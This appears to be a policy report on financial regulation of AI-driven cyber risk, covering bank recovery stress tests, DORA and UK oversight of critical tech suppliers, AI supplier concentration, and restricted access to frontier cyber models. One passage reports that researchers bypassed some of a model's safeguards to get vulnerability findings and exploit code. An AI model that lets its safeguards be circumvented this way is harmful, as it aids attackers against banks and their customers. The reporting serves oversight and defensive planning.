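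The ECB's 2026 stress test examined geopolitical risk. It was a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and requires each bank to work out what could cause it. Banks named cyber incidents and failures at suppliers as the most significant non-financial threats, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026). The ECB told them to include cyber risk and operational resilience in their own stress tests. Banks proposed remedies such as raising capital, cutting costs and selling businesses, but these would do little for a bank that could not make payments. The ECB also considered some of the banks' assumptions too optimistic.

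On its usual schedule, the ECB could next repeat its 2024 cyber test in 2028. It takes part in an EU-wide financial stress test every other year, most recently in 2025, and chooses its own subject in the years between. It could run an extra test sooner, but it would need many of the specialists who are now assessing the banks' action plans. Frank Elderson of the ECB's Executive Board warned in June that banks needed to become more resilient as AI changed the cyber threat. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience as AI reshapes cyber threats* says that regulators are intensifying their stress testing in response.

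Supervisors are also starting to include AI-driven attacks in test scenarios. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) says the Bank is working to include AI in several kinds of test, probably with more emphasis on attacks that disrupt many firms at once. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged banks to add AI-driven attacks to their resilience programmes and is also developing its new framework for testing recovery.

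The useful way to adapt a stress test for AI is to change its assumptions about what happens after a successful attack. If the scenario begins at that point, naming AI as the attacker would change little, because the bank has to restore the same database whether a person or a model damaged it. A scenario could instead have the attacker strike 20 banks on the same day, return while they are recovering, or damage the backups before anyone notices the intrusion. The Bank of England makes a similar point when it says that AI may change which scenarios count as severe but plausible.

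### Twenty banks and one recovery firm

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of victims matters. An attacker corrupts a bank's payments database, and from that moment the bank can't make reliable payments. Its staff need 6 hours to detect the problem, 8 to contain it and 20 to restore the system. The total is 34 hours, 10 more than the bank's impact tolerance of 24 hours. An ordinary stress test would reveal this, and the supervisor could tell the bank to recover faster.

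Now suppose the same attack hits 20 banks at once. All of them have hired the same specialist firm to restore their systems, and the firm can work for only five banks at a time. Every bank is ready for help after 14 hours, but 15 of them have to wait.

| Group | Wait for the recovery firm | Payments return after |
|---|---|---|
| First five banks | None | 34 hours |
| Next five | 20 hours | 54 hours |
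| Next five | 40 hours | 74 hours |
| Last five | 60 hours | 94 hours |

The last banks are without payments for almost four days. A supervisor who tested each of the 20 banks separately would have recorded an outage of 34 hours for each, which is correct for a bank recovering on its own.

Making each bank faster does not solve the problem. Suppose the banks respond to the supervisor's criticism by cutting detection to 2 hours, containment to 4 and restoration to 16. Each bank now recovers in 22 hours and meets its tolerance when tested alone. In the shared attack, though, the four groups recover after 22, 38, 54 and 70 hours, so 15 of the 20 banks still miss their tolerance. With the same recovery firm, all 20 would meet it only if each restoration took four and a half hours or less.

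The example leaves out that some banks would use their own staff, and that the recovery firm might divide its teams or hire more people. But the Bank of England's worst-case scenario includes the same problem, with suppliers unable to support all affected clients at once. Supervisors could check for this problem now by asking every bank which outside firms it would call after an attack and counting how often each firm is named.

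They could also consider the order of recovery. If five of the banks handle 70% of all payments, helping those five first would restore most of the system's capacity after 34 hours. If they were helped last, most payments could not be made until the fourth day. The recovery firm might follow the order set by its contracts or help whoever calls first, and neither method takes account of financial stability.

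Another approach is to depend less on the queue. The Bank of England is considering whether to set higher expectations for the most important systems. One option is for a bank to be able to rebuild its systems from empty machines in a separate, clean environment. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main system is down, which might mean processing only urgent payments. Both are expensive to keep ready for an event that may never happen, and a stand-in facility shared by many banks would become an attractive target.

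### What the tests cannot show

A penetration test shows what one team of attackers could do in a few months. CBEST scenarios use current threats, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, so they are realistic when the test begins. But if the newest AI model is better than the testers, a bank that kept them out may still be vulnerable to it. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because if testers got in with ordinary methods, a stronger attacker probably could too.

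The results also go out of date. Crisanto and colleagues cite an AISI estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every 4.7 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 200 times in the three years between two DORA tests. It would grow roughly eight to ten times just between the start of the Bank of England's 2026 test and the publication of its findings. Three years is a long time to rely on one penetration test, even though a 200-fold increase in task length doesn't mean banks would become 200 times easier to attack.

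Recovery tests should stay useful for longer than penetration tests. If a bank proved in 2024 that it could rebuild its database from a clean backup in 20 hours, that result becomes outdated mainly when the bank changes its systems or attackers become able to reach the backups too, not merely because newer models are released. Supervisors who can't test everything more often could run penetration tests more often on the systems that outsiders can reach, and repeat recovery tests after major changes.

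Each test also covers a narrow set of circumstances. A bank that can restore a damaged database may be unable to handle a slow theft of data or false payments that look genuine. The banks in the ECB's test also had time to prepare. According to Abidi and colleagues, the ECB shared a draft method and an outline of the scenario with the industry in July 2023, about six months before the test began. This was reasonable for a first attempt, but it means the results probably show banks at their best. A supervisor could withhold some details until the day of the test, such as which backup is unusable.

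The results are also difficult to convert into a capital requirement. Nobody can say how much more capital a bank should hold because it needs 34 hours to recover instead of 24. A fixed charge for a bad result would give banks a strong reason to choose easy targets and hide problems from their supervisors. But without any financial consequence, a bank may put off expensive repairs. The evidence on laggards suggests that close follow-up can provide much of the pressure, with a capital requirement used only for banks that do not respond.

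### Coordinating authorities during an attack

A serious attack on European banks would involve dozens of authorities. Bank supervisors, market regulators, central banks, finance ministries and cyber security agencies would each have part of the information, and each could take decisions that affect the others. One authority might tell banks to disconnect from a payment system while another was trying to keep it open.

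The ESRB recommended a common framework for this in a document published in January 2022. In July 2024 the three EU agencies that write detailed rules for banks, insurers and markets began setting it up as the EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). It has a secretariat, a forum that prepares and tests the arrangements, and a crisis group that brings authorities together during an incident. Each authority keeps its own powers, so the framework can help them agree but cannot impose a decision when they disagree.

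It also depends on banks reporting quickly. Under DORA, a bank has to send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the example above, the banks notice the attack after 6 hours. If they took as long as the rules allow, some reports would not arrive until hour 30, six hours after the impact tolerance had expired. Authorities might also receive 20 separate reports before anyone realised that they described the same attack. A faster informal warning, even one that later proved wrong, could be more useful than a complete report.

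### Central bank help when payments stop

Central banks can stop a shortage of cash from spreading after an attack, although they cannot repair a commercial bank's systems. Suppose Bank A has €200 million in its account at the central bank and must pay out €900 million this afternoon. It was expecting €1 billion from Bank B, but an attack has stopped Bank B's payments. Bank A is €700 million short, even though its own computers work. In the euro area, it can borrow the money overnight from the central bank if it provides enough collateral, such as government bonds. It repays the loan when Bank B's payment arrives.

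This works well if Bank B is back the next day. If 20 banks are out for up to 94 hours, the shortages last longer, and the healthy banks may run out of acceptable collateral. National central banks in the euro area can also give emergency loans to solvent banks on other terms. Operators can keep a settlement system open late to give banks more time to finish the day's payments. If the central bank's own settlement system fails, the euro area has a backup, but only for the most urgent payments.

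Central bank lending may not calm a crisis when nobody understands the attack. Baudino describes a scenario by Duffie and Younger in which firms hoard cash because they are unsure what has happened, even if they have not been attacked themselves. Many investment funds and other non-banks cannot borrow from the central bank, so support for banks might not reach them in time.

The attacked bank may be the hardest for a central bank to help. A central bank normally needs to know that a borrower is solvent and has good collateral. If an intruder has altered the bank's records, the bank may be unable to prove either until it has restored the records.

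## Overseeing the technology suppliers that banks share

A bank can test its own recovery, but not that of the cloud company that stores its data or the software maker whose programs it runs. It relies on its contracts with these suppliers and on what they tell it, and hundreds of other banks may depend on the same suppliers. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

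Supervisors hold each bank responsible for choosing and monitoring its suppliers. Some authorities also directly oversee critical third parties, the few suppliers so widely used that their failure could disrupt the financial system.

### What each bank has to do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) leaves a bank fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology from outside suppliers. Before signing a contract, the bank must investigate the supplier, consider how easily it could replace it, and check whether the contract would deepen its dependence on a company it already uses heavily. It must also consider any subcontractors, especially those outside the EU.

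The contract has to state where the supplier will process data, how the bank would get its data back if the supplier went bankrupt, and when the bank can leave. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function, broadly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The supplier must then let the bank and its supervisors inspect it, take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, and keep providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere.

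A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with an AI developer. A small bank will probably get a standard contract. If that contract lacks the required terms, the bank should not use the service for anything critical.

Banks must keep a register of all their technology contracts, showing which ones support critical functions. They report summary figures to supervisors every year and provide the full register on request. Supervisors can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share.

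For critical functions, the bank also needs a tested exit plan. Leaving an AI supplier can take longer than it seems, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Suppose a bank uses a model for 40 tasks and has four teams that each need two weeks to move one task to another model and test it. Moving all 40 takes 20 weeks. If the supplier gives 13 weeks' notice, the bank will have moved only 24 tasks when the service ends. The bank could ask for a longer transition period, or keep a second model ready for the most urgent tasks.

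The ECB has been pressing banks to close the remaining gaps in how they manage suppliers. It planned to check their progress through on-site inspections, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). The EU's financial authorities issued a statement in summer 2026 on technology risks from frontier AI. The statement sets out what they expect of banks and other financial firms but creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026). For now, this pressure reaches AI developers mainly through their contracts with customers.

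### Direct oversight in the EU

Under DORA, the European Banking Authority and its sister agencies for insurance and securities markets jointly designate critical suppliers. A supplier must first pass numerical tests of how widely financial firms use it, how important those firms are and how hard it would be to replace. The agencies then judge how much harm its failure would do. They assign each designated supplier a lead overseer, the agency responsible for the largest share of its customers' assets. If most of those assets belong to banks, the lead overseer is the European Banking Authority.

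The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate the supplier and inspect its premises. It can also recommend changes, for example to how the supplier installs patches or uses subcontractors. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total, which is only around 0.5% of its annual turnover.

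A supplier does not face these penalties for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not. If the explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer can publicly name the supplier. As a last resort, bank supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. They seem unlikely to do this quickly, since part of what makes a supplier critical is that banks cannot easily manage without it.

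The lead overseer has less power outside the EU. It can inspect premises there only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months for financial firms to keep using it, which at least gives the overseer a company within its jurisdiction. But WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that risk managers are unsure how far EU regulators can make foreign technology companies comply.

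### The British and American regimes

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Under *Critical third parties*, a chapter of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services and the number and types of firms that use them, but the law sets no numerical thresholds. The process takes about six months and will usually begin with a recommendation from a financial regulator, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

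British regulators can make binding rules for designated suppliers, which gives them a stronger power over those suppliers than the EU's lead overseers have. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) notes that the regulators have already set out in rules the outcomes they expect. However, they oversee only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, not everything a large technology company does, which keeps the regime manageable.

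The United States has no comparable designation, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them itself. The law covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", and the bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or the service starting, whichever comes first.

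Under this law, a regulator can examine a supplier without showing that it matters to the whole system, and a contract with one bank can be enough. The regulator could probably examine an AI model that processes a bank's payments, but a general subscription that programmers use to write code fits the law's wording less well. The law does not cover services to insurers, and the regulator of credit unions has lacked a similar power over credit unions' suppliers since 2001.

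| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the supplier | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury | Federal bank regulators, with no formal designation |
| Main test | Numerical thresholds, then a judgement about importance | Failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | The supplier performs a covered service for a bank |
| Main powers | Information, inspections and recommendations | Information and binding rules | Examination of the service |
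| Main weakness | No fine for rejecting a recommendation | Covers only designated systemic services | No system-wide list of critical suppliers |

Many of the same companies serve banks in Britain and the EU, so their financial authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. It lets them compare findings and avoid asking a supplier for conflicting changes.

### Which suppliers are on the lists

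The European authorities published their first list of critical technology providers to the financial sector on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The list also includes data centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

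The authorities chose these companies using firms' registers and a detailed assessment, and let each company respond before the final decision (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Oversight has been fully operational since January 2026.

Britain's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also runs the Aladdin technology platform,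 which many financial institutions use. The government expects the list to remain short.

CrowdStrike, whose faulty update caused the worldwide outage of July 2024, is on neither list. The authorities may have good reasons for leaving it off, such as the availability of competing products, but the outage shows that a supplier outside the regimes can still stop many firms at once.

Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models through their cloud businesses, which are listed, so overseers can already examine some AI services that banks buy, but they have no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

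At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also says this could eventually happen.

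### How concentrated the supply of AI is

In October 2025 the FSB published a report on how authorities monitor AI in finance, with a case study of dependence on suppliers of generative AI. It identified reliance on a few suppliers as a vulnerability and considered how authorities could measure it. They would need to know how critical a service is, its supplier's market share and how easily firms could switch. The report gives good reasons to expect a problem, but it does not reliably measure the problem's size, because many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

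The ESRB reported in July 2026 that all but one of the leading AI suppliers used by the financial sector are headquartered outside the EU. The ECB has said that the use of AI in finance concentrates activity at a few American suppliers. It advises financial institutions to map their AI and cloud dependencies and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

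None of this evidence shows how many banks would have to stop an important service if a particular model became unavailable. A bank whose staff use a model to summarise reports could probably work without it for a week, but a few hours might be too long for a bank that uses it to screen every payment for fraud.

Registers can also make AI supply look less concentrated than it is. Suppose 100 banks buy fraud-detection software from ten companies, each serving ten banks. If seven of those companies have built their software on the same AI model, 70 banks depend on its developer. A supervisor who counted only direct contracts would miss this shared dependence.

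The ESRB warns that DORA's registers may not fully capture dependencies further down the supply chain. Some institutions are also exempt from keeping a register, so the registers would not cover the whole system even if each one were complete.

### An imaginary AI developer under DORA

The numerical tests are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). A supplier has to pass all of them before the authorities make their broader assessment. The right-hand column shows an imaginary AI developer in an EU with 4,000 banks. About 1,500 of these banks use its model, 600 of them for critical or important functions.

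| Test | Threshold | Imaginary developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | At least 10% of firms in one category, such as banks, use it for critical functions | 600 of 4,000 banks, or 15% |
| Customers' assets | Those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets | 45% |
| Systemic banks | One global systemically important bank, three other systemically important banks, or one of those others with a very high importance score | Two global systemically important banks |
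| Systemic firms other than banks | One systemic market infrastructure, such as a clearing house, or three other systemic firms | One clearing house |
| Difficulty of replacement | At least 10% of firms in a category have no adequate alternative or would find it very difficult to switch | 450 of 4,000 banks, or about 11% |

This developer passes every test. The authorities would then consider how badly an interruption would affect its customers, how those customers depend on one another and whether real alternatives exist. If they decided to go ahead, the developer would have six weeks to respond. Oversight would have to start within a month of the final notification.

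A different mix of uses would keep the developer out. Suppose only 200 of its 1,500 bank customers used the model for critical functions, while the rest used it to draft emails and summarise documents. The developer's share would fall to 5%, half the threshold. This may be close to the current situation. Lagarde said in September that most uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But a model can support a critical function even when a person makes every decision, for example if staff can't clear suspicious payments without its advice.

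Each bank decides which functions are critical when it fills in its register. It has some incentive to label few functions as critical, because stricter contract terms apply to those that are. Supervisors could check a bank's labels by asking what would happen if it switched the AI model off for a day.

A developer that served only the largest banks could also fail the test of customer numbers. If its customers were the 100 largest of 4,000 banks and held 80% of all bank assets, it would easily pass the asset test but would serve only 2.5% of banks. It might still pass both tests in a smaller category. If there were 12 clearing houses, for example, two customers would be about 17% of the category, although they would also need to hold at least 10% of its assets.

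The replacement test may be the hardest for an AI developer to meet. In the example, 600 banks use the model for critical functions, and two-thirds of them, or 400, would have to find switching very difficult or have no adequate alternative. Many banks may be able to switch between competing models, particularly if they have good exit plans. Banks would then depend less on the developer, so it would make sense not to designate it.

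However, a second AI supplier that could take on one bank may lack the computing capacity to take on 600 in the same week, even if each bank truthfully reports that it has an alternative. The regulation covers whether an alternative supplier has the required capacity. The authorities should therefore add up the capacity banks would need in an emergency instead of accepting each bank's answer separately.

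Authorities could also underestimate a developer's share when banks buy its model through a cloud company. Suppose 150 of the 600 banks have a contract with the developer and the other 450 use its model through a cloud company. If the authorities counted only direct contracts, the developer's share would be just under 4%, well below the threshold.

DORA also lets the authorities count indirect reliance through subcontractors, and the European Commission says they should assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. If the cloud company passes the banks' requests to the developer's servers, all 600 banks could count as relying on the developer. But the authorities need to know about the link, and the register may list only the cloud company.

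The answer is less clear if the cloud company runs its own copy of the model, because the developer may then only license the model while the cloud company provides the service to banks. If the cloud company is already on the list, its overseer can ask how it tests and updates the model, but this is less direct than questioning the developer that trained it.

### Attackers' models and software without a supplier

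Even a designated AI developer might pose a danger that these regimes do not cover, because an attacker can use a model that the bank has not bought and that is therefore not in the bank's register. The attacker may also run an open model on their own computer, in which case there is no account to close.

Designating a developer that does serve banks would help only a little. DORA's lead overseer checks how the developer manages the technology risk it may pose to financial firms, but DORA directs this assessment mainly towards services that support the firms' critical functions. The topics it lists include availability, data security and recovery plans, but not whether a model is safe to release. An ambitious overseer could still argue that the assessment covers the risk of criminals using the model against those firms. The British regime has a similar limit, because the Treasury has to consider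 a failure in the services that a company provides to financial firms, and an attacker can use a model without any such failure.

A cyber security agency and a financial overseer can have conflicting aims. The agency might want a developer to shut down a model that criminals are using, while the overseer might be reluctant to see it shut down suddenly because banks use the same model to screen payments. The two authorities would need to agree in advance on how much warning banks should get.

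Oversight could still reduce cyber risk in less direct ways. The lead overseer can examine the developer's own security, which matters if intruders could reach customers through the developer's systems or steal a powerful model. It could also examine how quickly designated cloud and software companies install patches. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. One improvement at a cloud company used by 500 banks may do more good than writing to each bank separately.

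Open-source software is harder to oversee. Anyone can use, inspect and change its code, usually without signing a contract, and volunteers maintain many important components. PHP and the Linux kernel, which both needed many security fixes in 2026, are open source. A bank's register might list the company that runs its website but not the people who maintain the PHP code the site runs on. There may be no company for the authorities to designate, and a volunteer could give up the project in response to new duties.

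The ESRB concludes that banks cannot manage these shared dependencies individually, and wants a coordinated response that includes open-source maintainers as well as AI developers, software companies and authorities. It does not say who should pay. Banks benefit from the software, so it would be reasonable for them to pay into a shared fund for testing and repairing the components they use most, which would probably cost them much less than an outage.

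Supervisors could ask banks for a list of the software components in their most important systems, including those inside products they buy. If a serious flaw was found in one of these components, supervisors could quickly work out which banks were exposed and which services might fail. Banks would need help from their suppliers to compile the lists, and supervisors would have to protect the lists carefully, since an attacker could use them to choose targets. The lists would go out of date quickly unless banks updated them automatically.

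### Whether to designate AI developers

The case for designation gets stronger as banks depend more on AI. A single bank may not know how an AI developer would recover from an outage, or which cloud company it relies on. A lead overseer can ask on behalf of every customer and compare the answers with those of other developers. Crisanto and colleagues warn that the effects of a disruption or policy decision at one supplier can spread across firms and countries. An overseer could identify this risk before it caused a failure, although it could not stop a foreign government from using export controls to restrict access to a model.

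Developers may also want to be designated, because official oversight might reassure banks and reduce the number of separate questionnaires developers have to answer. DORA allows a supplier to apply for designation, and the authorities have to decide within six months, so a developer that applied at the end of 2026 would have an answer by about the middle of 2027. It would still have to meet the criteria, and could be refused if it had few critical uses.

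Bank managers may treat designation as official approval and check the developer less carefully, even though DORA leaves them responsible. A developer may also tell banks that they don't need to inspect it because an official overseer already has. Banks that see designated suppliers as safer may buy more from them, which would increase concentration risk.

Oversight may also be too slow for this market. The lead overseer has up to three months after an inspection to issue recommendations, and the developer then has 60 days to respond. If the inspection itself takes six months, nearly a year could pass before the overseer knows whether the developer intends to change anything. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Recommendations about the developer's security, backup systems and notice periods would remain useful longer than those about one model's behaviour.

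On balance, the European authorities should designate an AI developer once it meets the existing criteria, for the same reasons they designated cloud companies. They should not lower the thresholds just because frontier models can help attackers, since designation gives them little influence over that risk. It is more urgent to find out which AI models support banks' critical functions, including models that banks use through other suppliers. Supervisors can already ask banks for this information, and they need it to determine whether a developer meets the criteria.

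## Getting access to restricted models and sharing the flaws they find

A bank needs a model about as good as the attackers' to find the flaws in its own code before they do. Since April 2026, however, developers have often kept their strongest models for cyber work in restricted-access programmes, which admit only chosen or verified users. Supervisors have no power to get a bank admitted, but they can encourage the banks that are to tell the others what they find.

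### What access is worth to a bank

About 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview in April. In their first weeks with it, they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). One of these organisations, the internet company Cloudflare, found around 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them high or critical. In May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited in Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

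Most of these numbers come from the developer and its partners, and they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker would have found. Older models could also find unknown flaws in complex software, but they were much worse at exploiting them. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built about ten times as many working exploits as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on the ExploitGym test. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, so a bank with the stronger model can decide more reliably which flaws to fix first.

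The benefit of access also depends on who wrote the software. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the patch is safer, whether or not it has access to the model. But nobody outside a bank is likely to search the bank's own payment code, so access is most valuable to large banks and market infrastructures that write a lot of their own software. A small bank that rents its main system would gain more if the supplier had access, and the supplier could then repair the code for every bank it serves.

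### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

Anthropic chose the members of its programme, Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes the programme at that stage as invite-only and limited to a small group of US firms.

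When Anthropic added members in June, it looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its security requirements.

This is a sensible way to choose among makers of global software, but it favours large countries. A payment system that serves 10 million people falls far short of 100 million, but its failure could stop a whole national economy. Anthropic did not describe the figure as a minimum, so it could still admit such a system, but a financial supervisor would probably rank the candidates differently.

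OpenAI verified users instead of inviting a small group. It introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. In May it extended the programme to GPT-5.5, so that verified defenders would get fewer refusals in authorised security work. It also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable.

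| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| How users get in | Anthropic selects organisations | OpenAI verifies identity and trustworthiness |
| Main grounds | Harm that an attack on the organisation's code could do, and its own security | Authorised defensive work |
| What they get | Mythos Preview, and for some members Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and for some users GPT-5.5-Cyber |
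| What everyone else gets | No comparable Anthropic model until Fable 5 in June | GPT-5.5 with the normal safeguards |

The two approaches moved closer together over the summer. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI, by contrast, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners and told the US government who was taking part. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the limit.

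Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes. The *Financial Times*, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, named several organisations with access, including the payment messaging network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. None of those is a bank supervisor. There is good reason for secrecy, since criminals could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal. But a supervisor cannot ask a bank to share its findings without knowing that the bank has the model, so it should ask every large bank directly whether it has access.

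### Access from April to September 2026

In April most members were American. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe said that month that British banks would have Mythos within a week. Six weeks later the banks were still waiting. Anonymous sources quoted in a Reuters story on London South East expected European banks to get access within days or weeks.

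On 13 May Frank Elderson of the ECB confirmed that euro-area banks did not have Mythos. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said, and argued that it made action more urgent. By then the ECB had dropped its quiet approach of April. It called major lenders to an urgent meeting and encouraged American banks with access to share their findings with European ones, according to National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. The ECB had some influence over the American banks because it supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of groups such as JPMorgan Chase.

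CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and European finance ministers had also asked Anthropic for access to Mythos without success, while OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5 to dozens of organisations in the EU. Anthropic's caution had given OpenAI, its main competitor, a commercial opening. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission after Anthropic restricted Mythos, Payment Expert (2026) reported.

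On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200 organisations. The new countries included Australia, Japan, India and Canada. Crisanto and colleagues also list seven of the EU's 27 members, and the ESRB confirms that some EU countries still had no access.

Ten days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

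The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, and that the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. This is Anthropic's account of a dispute about its own product. If it is accurate, the order withheld little from attackers, because they could have used the other models.

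American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the government approved access for about 100 vetted organisations, including banks and government agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Crisanto and colleagues also give 1 July as the date for foreign access to Mythos 5, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Some foreign partners therefore probably waited longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

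The ESRB wrote in its July report that the order had effectively halted Glasswing. That seems too strong, because Anthropic said in June that its other models were unaffected, which would include Mythos Preview. The evidence better supports the ESRB's broader point that EU institutions cannot assume they will get early access to future models.

On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months from the model's release to selected partners. The *Financial Times* had listed ENISA among the organisations with Mythos access in June, so the agency may have had access to the older Mythos Preview in the meantime. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity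 agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA could use Mythos 5 to test software that many banks share, though its access does not extend to the banks themselves.

### Sovereign access risk

Therese McCarthy Hockey of the Australian supervisor APRA called this problem sovereign access risk in a speech on 24 June, while both models were still restricted. The term refers to the danger that a bank loses a model it depends on because of a regulatory decision in another country. She distinguished it from the risk of an outage or cyberattack at the supplier, and told boards to ask who controls access to a model, what happens if it is withdrawn and what the fallback is.

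The June order matches this description closely. A foreign government made the decision, it took effect at once, and no bank could have prevented it with a better contract. Using an American data centre would not have helped either, because the order depended on the user's nationality. Australian organisations had been admitted to Glasswing only ten days before.

The damage was probably small. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any bank could have built an important process on them, and Anthropic's older models continued to work. American users lost access too, though the vetted ones got it back sooner. The episode shows that such an order can come overnight, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that banks had used for a year.

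Suppose a bank uses a model to sort 1,000 security alerts a day, and its staff can check only 300 by hand. If the bank lost the model for 19 days, 13,300 alerts would go unchecked. With a weaker fallback model that could sort another 600 a day, the backlog would be 1,900.

Many banks would choose a second American developer as their fallback, which protects them if the first has an outage but helps less if the US government decides to restrict access. In the last days of June, export controls covered Anthropic's newest models, and OpenAI limited its newest to trusted partners at the government's request. A bank could still use GPT-5.5, but it could not count on getting the latest model from either company. An open model that the bank has already downloaded is harder to take away, and it may be good enough for sorting alerts.

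The ESRB says governments might deliberately use access to models as leverage over other countries, and compares future controls with past export restrictions on encryption. Nothing in the published account of the June order suggests that this was its purpose, but a bank that loses access to its model has the same problem whatever the government's motive.

### Passing on what the models find

Banks without access to restricted models can still benefit if others share what they learn. A bank can pass on a specific flaw, signs of an attack in progress, or general lessons about how to use the models. General lessons are the easiest to share, and specific flaws are the hardest because criminals could exploit any that haven't been fixed.

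Authorities in several countries have set up groups to get access to restricted models and share the flaws these models find. The obstacles in the table are mostly inferences from what each group shares and who takes part.

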